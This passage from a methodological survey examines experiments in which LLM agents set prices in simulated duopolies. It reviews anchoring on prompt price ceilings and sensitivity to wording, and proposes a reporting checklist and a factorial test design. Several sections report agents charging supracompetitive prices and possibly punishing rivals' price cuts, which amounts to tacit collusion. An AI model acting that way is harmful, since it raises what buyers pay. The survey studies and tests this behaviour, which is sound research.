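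Low prices can also be misleading. The agent that trained against itself priced almost exactly at Nash, but it was following a fixed rule of adding 50 cents to a cost of $1. When the researchers multiplied all money amounts by 10, it still added 50 cents, and its index fell to −0.94. These results come from small models and mostly scripted rivals, so they show what this kind of training can produce but don't establish what commercial models have learned.

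### Price ceilings and other numbers in the prompt

In theory, multiplying all money amounts by the same number doesn't affect the index, so rescaling them is a useful test for anchoring. When Tran and Yu used their own prompt to test untrained models, a tenfold increase changed the index in six of seven cases. It fell from 0.96 to 0.25 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.85 to −0.09 for Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Garra found no significant effect for DeepSeek-V3.1, so models may differ in how strongly they anchor. Irrelevant numbers can even override what a model has learned. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B switched from their usual price to $1.34 and stayed there.

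A more important number in the usual duopoly prompt is the price above which no customer would buy. Fish and colleagues included it to discourage extreme prices. They set it at about $4.51, which is 2.34 times the price that maximizes joint profit, and drew the multiple at random. Logit demand has no such limit, since a few buyers remain at any price, so the number is the experimenter's choice.

Cahyono found how much this number can matter in a pilot meant to test whether collusion survives when a firm's agent is replaced. Five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents played Fish and colleagues' duopoly with the profit prompt for 30 periods. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once there had been two periods in which both firms charged between about $1.70 and $2.31. Three pairs met that definition, and the other two stayed above the joint-profit price. Cahyono then ran three versions of each market for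 10 more periods, one with both original agents, one with a fresh agent replacing one of them, and one with fresh agents replacing both.

In the three colluding markets, both prices stayed in the range in all 30 periods when both agents stayed, in 9 of 30 when one was replaced, and in 1 of 30 when both were. Prices left the range because the new agents opened near the ceiling in their prompt and pushed prices up, which left buyers worse off. The results are therefore not evidence that replacing agents breaks up collusion. Cahyono concluded that the pilot couldn't test persistence, because the new agents had no competitive price to return to.

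The same problem affects ordinary runs in which the prompt states a price ceiling. Agents that open near the ceiling approach the Nash price from above, so if they stop adjusting too soon, they will end at a supracompetitive price without any threat of punishment. Two agents that read the same ceiling may also open at similar prices and look coordinated. If every run uses the same ceiling, the results can't show how much the final price depends on it. Running the same market with ceilings of $3 and $4.50 would test this directly.

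Anchoring on a price ceiling is unlikely to explain every high price. In Riemer and colleagues' markets, prices started near the Nash equilibrium and still rose, although the $2.89 ceiling in the prompt could have influenced the increase.

### Price levels and tested mechanisms

Most experiments with LLM sellers show that prices are above the Nash level but don't determine why. The table lists what evidence the main studies provide besides price levels.

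| Agents | Evidence beyond the price level | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs | Forced price cuts | Punishment, though the programs also react to price rises |
| GPT-5.2, tested by Tran and Yu | Forced price cuts, with and without a long-run goal | Punishment, but cartel-like prices in only two of eight markets |
| GPT-4, Fish and colleagues | Implanted notes; responses in ordinary play | Notes about price wars raise prices; punishment untested |
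| GPT-4, *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* | Play against fixed and best-replying programs | GPT-4 can stay at Nash; cause of its restraint untested |
| DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues | Changes to the stated discount factor | Stated patience raises prices; cause untested |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Bichler and colleagues | Changes to what agents see; keywords in their notes | High prices depend on information; punishment untested |
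| Four low-cost models, Lee | Responses to rivals' cuts in ordinary play | Opening prices persist because firms rarely respond later |
| Firms that divide markets, Lin and colleagues | Firms stay out of markets they have left | Fear of retaliation or too little experimentation |

Whether high prices come from collusion or error doesn't affect what buyers pay or the claim that LLM agents can charge supracompetitive prices, but it does matter for the claim that they collude tacitly. Among prompted LLMs, tacit collusion has direct support only for GPT-5.2. Several agents with some of the highest profits in these experiments, including GPT-4 with the profit prompt and Gemini 3 Flash with a full price history, have not yet been tested with forced price cuts.

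## A proposed standard for reporting and testing robustness

Seemingly small choices in the specification can move LLM agents' prices from competitive to near-monopoly levels, so other researchers need a full record of it to check a result. They also need to know how the result changes when the specification does. Researchers who simulate societies with LLMs face the same problem, and in 2026 they proposed several standards. They designed these for studies of opinions, social conventions and cooperation, but much of what they proposed also suits studies of markets.

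### What existing proposals cover

Many researchers describe agent-based models with a template called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which dates from 2006. It has a section for the rules that agents follow but none for the text an LLM reads before it acts. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) adds five blocks: the agent's memory and possible actions, its assigned identity, the model and its settings, each call to the model, and validation. The block on calls is the most detailed. There, researchers record the fixed text word for word, how the program turns data into text, how much history it includes, how it extracts an answer, and what it does when it can't find one.

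Downes and colleagues then checked whether a reader could rebuild 28 published simulations from the papers and their linked files. Details were missing or incomplete for 77 percent of the items on building prompts and reading answers. Only 2 of 27 papers gave even partial information on how often the program failed to read a reply. Such failures can change a result, as when Pechon-Elkins and Chun's program recorded a model's empty replies as defections. One person did all the scoring, and none of the 28 papers is an oligopoly pricing study, so the 77 percent is only a rough guide to pricing research.

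Downes and colleagues also rebuilt a naming game in which 24 agents meet in pairs, each picks one of two letters, and both gain points if the letters match. The original prompt asks the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. With that prompt, 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When they addressed the model as the player, all 20 did, and agreement took about 5 rounds instead of 16. The original paper states the observer instruction, so the risk is that readers overlook it. Six other variants, such as listing the oldest round first, made no detectable difference, but 20 runs per version could reveal only large effects.

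For a market experiment, ODD+LLM leaves out the Nash and joint-profit prices, the price index and tests for punishment of price cuts. It also doesn't require researchers to check whether the experiment ended the way they told the agents it would. A mismatch of this kind led to one of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's corrections.

A full description doesn't show which details matter. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose testing them using a taxonomy called TRAILS, which separates changes to the simulated system from changes to how the prompt presents it. In one test, two GPT-5.2 agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and each prompt told the agent to maximize its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. The agents cooperated 98 percent of the time when these instructions were a short paragraph and 23 percent when they were a bulleted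 list. The bullets emphasized competition slightly more, but a table with almost the same words produced 97 percent cooperation, so the wording alone can't explain the drop. For DeepSeek-V3.2, switching from paragraph to bullets changed cooperation by only about one percentage point.

Ye and colleagues also found that tests against fixed opponents poorly predicted how two LLMs would play each other. Switching from paragraph to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Switching from paragraph to table changed it by 59 points against the programs and by 1 point against a copy. A pricing agent that seems insensitive to wording when it faces a fixed rival could therefore be sensitive to it in a duopoly with another LLM.

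Their audit card turns the taxonomy into five steps. Researchers state the claim, choose the changes to test, set the criterion for success before seeing any results, report the effects, and limit the claim to what those effects support. They also decide whether each change has a meaningful counterpart in the real setting. Real firms differ in what they know about rivals, so if high prices disappear when sellers can't see each other's prices, the claim is "scope-limited". Multiplying every money amount by 10 has no such counterpart, so the large drop in Qwen3-32B's index after that change would make a claim of high prices "implementation-sensitive". The other two verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive".

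TRAILS does not cover the choice of outcome measure, which can determine the conclusion of a market study. In Lee's study, for example, firms run by GPT-5 nano priced above the monopoly level but earned no extra profit. Ye and colleagues also tested their method only on the prisoner's dilemma and a simulated social network.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the concern that LLM agents behave more alike than people do. It recommends reporting the spread of behaviour as well as the average, comparing it with human data, and actively looking for studies with contradictory findings. Of the 21 simulations it reviewed, 14 were compared in some way with human or real-world evidence, but the spread was examined in only 9. Human data are less important for pricing experiments, because firms would deploy the LLM agents themselves, which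 need not resemble people. Looking for contradictory findings is still useful. A reader who knew only Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 results might think that prices exceed Nash with either prompt ending, but Garra's DeepSeek results contradict this.

Bichler and colleagues offer the closest thing to a list of what to test and report for markets. They recommend that tests vary rival-price visibility, the form of the history and of the answer, the time between decisions and the length of memory. They also recommend that firms log the model version, the prompt, what the agent saw and remembered, its recommended price, the sampling procedure and any human override. Bichler and colleagues say that this is not a complete audit protocol. It has no pass mark or minimum number of runs, and it omits the stated horizon and any price ceiling. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification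 Requirements* argues that agents should pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions, but that test would also need to specify these details.

### A checklist for LLM markets

The checklist below is a new proposal that no journal or standards body has adopted. It takes the parts of these standards that suit markets and adds items that LLM pricing experiments have shown to be necessary. The last column gives the entries for the GPT-4 duopoly of Fish and colleagues.

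| What to report | Why | Fish and colleagues' duopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Game, demand and costs, with Nash and joint-profit prices for every version | The same price can be competitive in one market and collusive in another | Price setting with logit demand; $1.47 and $1.93 |
| Horizon as run and as told to the agents | Agents can respond only to the ending they expect | 300 periods; the prompt asks for long-run profit and gives no end |
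| Information each agent receives | Hiding or summarizing data can halve the index | Own price, sales and profit, and the rival's price, for up to 100 periods; no demand formula |
| Full prompts, including any price ceiling | Wording and irrelevant numbers can move prices | Profit and undercutting endings; ceiling of about $4.51 |
| Interface and memory, including the handling of unreadable replies | A program's substitute answers can look like the model's decisions | One price per period; the model rewrites its plans and insights each time |
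| Model version, settings and dates of use | Models differ, and providers update them | GPT-4, December 2023 and January 2024 |
| Number of independent runs | Periods within a run depend on one another | 21 per prompt |
| Outcome measure and the periods it covers | Price and profit can disagree, and early periods include experimentation | Price and profit over the last 50 periods |
| Tests of why prices are high | High prices can result from error | Lone seller, implanted notes and responses in ordinary play; no forced price cuts |

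Researchers need to recalculate the benchmark prices whenever they change demand, costs or the number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues' five-seller markets looked almost competitive when measured against the two-seller Nash price. If no finite price maximizes joint profit, as in the market of *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, researchers can report profit relative to its Nash level and its upper limit.

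The row on horizons needs two entries even when they match, because "300 periods" alone doesn't show whether the agents knew which period was the last.

### What the main studies changed

The table scores the main experiments in eleven studies of LLM markets. V means the researchers varied a choice while keeping most others fixed, F means they kept it the same, and U means they did not state it.

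| Study | Market or payoffs | Horizon or patience | Information or memory | Prompt wording | Number or mix of sellers | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | V | V | V | V | V | 12 or 21 in duopolies |
| Keppo and colleagues | F | V | V | V | V | 5 or 10 |
| Bichler and colleagues | V | F | V | V | V | 1 to 10 |
| Lee | F | F | F | F | V | 20 |
| Garra | V | F | F | V | F | 7 or 21 |
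| Tran and Yu | F | V | F | V | V | 8 for GPT-5.2 |
| Yao and colleagues | V | V | V | V | V | U |
| *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* | F | F | F | F | V | 3 or 9 |
| Lin and colleagues | V | F | F | F | F | 10 in the first version |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | V | F | F | V | V | 15 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | F | F | V | V | V | 10 |

The scores measure how many choices a study varied, not how well it tested them. Yao and colleagues varied all five, but readers can't judge how reliable the differences are without the number of runs. Lee varied only the mix of sellers but ran each of 11 mixtures 20 times. Fish and colleagues score a V for patience, although in theory the instruction they added was too weak to make the agents impatient.

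Seven of the eleven studies kept the horizon and patience fixed, while nine varied the sellers. None appears to have compared two price ceilings, even though the opening prices of Lee's Gemini and Claude agents may have come from the limits in their prompt.

Most of these experiments start from one specification and change one choice at a time. Such a test can show that hiding rivals' prices lowers prices with one prompt, but not whether it would with another prompt.

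### A minimum design

A factorial experiment varies several choices together in a planned pattern, so every run helps measure every effect. The following five choices would suit the usual logit duopoly.

| Choice | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt ending | Profit | Undercutting |
| Rival's past prices | Shown | Hidden |
| Form of history | Every period | Summary for each price |
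| Stated price ceiling | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| Ending described in the prompt | None | Exactly 300 periods |

These settings have 32 possible combinations, but 16 are enough. Label the first setting of each choice +1 and the second −1, and run only the combinations whose five labels multiply to +1. Each setting then appears in 8 of the 16 combinations, or cells, and each pair of settings from two different choices appears in 4. With 10 runs per cell, two agents and 300 periods, the experiment takes

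16 × 10 × 2 × 300 = 96,000 model calls

To measure the effect of one choice, the researcher compares the average index in the 80 runs with its first setting and the 80 with its second. Suppose the index varies between runs of the same cell with a standard deviation of 0.3. This is roughly the spread in Bichler and colleagues' five runs with hidden rival prices, which ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. The standard error of the difference is then

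0.3 × √(1/80 + 1/80) ≈ 0.047

At the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. For this design, that is an effect of about 0.13, or about 0.16 with a correction for testing five choices.

Bichler and colleagues' interface tests used five runs per cell. Comparing two cells of that size gives a standard error of 0.19 and can reliably detect an effect of about 0.53, or about 0.6 with the exact test for such small samples. In their experiment, hiding rivals' prices lowered the index by 0.41. If both cells varied enough to give that standard error, the comparison would miss an effect of 0.41 about half the time.

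If the same 160 runs were split between a control and five versions that each change one choice, each of the six would get about 27 runs, and the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.23. The factorial design can detect smaller effects. It can also show whether the effect of one choice depends on another, if that effect differs by at least 0.27 between the other choice's two settings.

That may not be sensitive enough. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, hiding rivals' prices lowered the index by 0.19 more when agents had full histories than when they had summaries. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 20 runs per cell, or 192,000 calls.

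Using half the combinations also makes some effects impossible to separate. For instance, the measured effect of the prompt ending includes any effect that appears only when the other four choices all combine. Researchers usually assume such four-way effects are small, though nobody has tested this in LLM markets.

Each run can also include a forced price cut. Near the end, the program can make two copies of the market, cut one firm's price in one copy, and let both continue for 10 periods. This adds only 40 calls per run, or 6,400 in total. With this test, the study would show which settings lead agents to punish undercutting as well as which ones raise prices.

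The same design could also help fill the largest gap in the evidence. If researchers replaced the price ceiling with a choice between setting prices and setting quantities, they could compare the two games with the same agents, costs and buyers. They would need to score each game against its own Nash price and give the agents equivalent information in both.

### Specification curves

With 16 cells and several ways to measure the outcome, a single average can hide most of what an experiment found. A specification curve instead charts the result of every defensible version of a study, sorted from lowest to highest, with marks below each result to show the choices behind it.

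Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used such a chart to compare the results of 150 AI coding agents that independently analysed the same stock-market data. The agents disagreed even on whether market efficiency had risen or fallen over time. Many had measured how strongly each price change predicts the next. Among these, the median estimate was a rise of 1.6 percent a year for agents that ignored the sign of this relationship and a fall of 0.6 percent a year for those that kept it. The chart shows this split, whereas the overall median is close to zero and suggests that little had changed.

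Bichler and colleagues' twelve interface versions can be sorted in the same way. Six have an average index of 0.56 or less, and the other six 0.97 or more. The lower six all used a summarized history, hidden rival prices or both, while the higher six used neither. Versions in which agents answered with probabilities are in both groups.

Researchers can also draw a curve for choices they make after a run, without new model calls. Fish and colleagues' GPT-5.2 markets, for example, would have several scores on this curve, depending on whether the score uses the mean price, the median price or profit. Varying the averaging window as well would show whether prices were still falling when the runs ended.

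A specification curve should include only defensible versions. Gao and Xiao had one AI agent list the possible analyses of a published study and another reject invalid ones before anyone saw a result. In a market experiment, a five-seller index that uses the two-seller Nash price would fail such a check. The share of versions with high prices isn't a probability, because it depends on which versions the researchers chose to test. Half of Bichler and colleagues' versions had prices close to the monopoly level, but this doesn't mean that half of all firms would deploy their agents that way.

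### Matching claims to evidence

A study that tests one specification supports a claim only about that specification. For Bichler and colleagues' control runs, an accurate summary is that two Gemini 3 Flash sellers charged close to the joint-profit price in five runs when they had the profit prompt, full histories and each other's past prices. "LLM sellers collude" is too broad because changing any of these conditions could change the result.

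A comparison that changes only one choice can support a causal claim within the tested conditions. Garra's results show that the undercutting prompt lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices in the logit duopoly. Concluding from them that encouraging exploration lowers LLM prices in general would go too far, because Neves and Bussmann mostly found the opposite with different wording.

Claims about the direction of an effect need less evidence than claims about its size. Several experiments suggest that giving agents less information about rivals lowers prices when all the firms use the same model. A precise figure such as 0.41 applies only to one model, prompt and market. Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They found that researchers claimed only qualitative patterns for 18 of the 21 simulations reviewed.

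High prices alone don't establish collusion. Researchers who have measured only prices can call the result "supracompetitive pricing", which doesn't imply a cause. To call it "tacit collusion", they should also show that rivals respond to a price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable, and that this response depends on future profit. GPT-5.2 meets the second condition in Tran and Yu's tests, but the evidence on the first is inconclusive.

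### Cost, new models and empty compliance

The proposed minimum standard requires 96,000 calls, which is within the range that researchers have managed. Fish and colleagues' 42 original duopoly runs took 25,200 calls. Lee's experiment took 176,000, with 220 runs of four firms over 200 periods, though Lee used inexpensive models.

A team with less money could run 8 cells instead of 16. This would need 48,000 calls and could detect effects of about 0.19. However, the team could no longer separate the effect of a single choice from the joint effects of pairs. Shortening the runs would be a worse way to save money, because Keppo and colleagues' patient duopolies took 195 periods on average to settle. Checking the analysis is much cheaper than running new markets. Gao and Xiao's method takes hours of agent time and tens of dollars per paper, but it works only on existing data.

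Another objection is that results go out of date when a new model appears. This is true of price levels, and sometimes of the effects themselves. In one of Bichler and colleagues' markets, even turning on reasoning in GPT-5.6 Terra changed how the firms split the profit. But a complete specification lets researchers repeat the experiment on the new model, as Fish and colleagues did with GPT-5.2 and Garra with DeepSeek-V3.1. Including at least one open-weight model in every study would also help, because researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later. Providers can change commercial models without notice, and none of the 28 papers Downes and colleagues reviewed recorded the identifier that would reveal such a change.

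The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can complete a checklist without testing anything that might overturn their result. They could try five nearly identical paraphrases and call the finding robust. Gao and Xiao's results suggest this concern is realistic. In five of the ten published studies they examined, a claim of robustness did not hold up in the study's own data. The published papers mostly omitted the choices most likely to overturn a conclusion.

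Researchers could make selective reporting harder by registering the tests and the criterion for success before the first run, publishing the code and every model reply, and asking someone outside the team to choose some of the variants. A journal could also give a completed checklist to a second team to see whether that team's markets produce a similar index. Downes and colleagues have not yet tested ODD+LLM this way, so nobody knows how much such standards improve replication.

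A common standard could also make findings look more robust than they are if everyone copies the same example. When Gao and Xiao showed their 150 agents the five top-rated reports, the agents' estimates moved much closer together, largely because the agents imitated those reports. Many LLM pricing studies already use the same duopoly, the same demand parameters and variations on the same prompt. A standard that fixed those choices would make results easier to compare, but agreement among the studies would be weak evidence about other markets.
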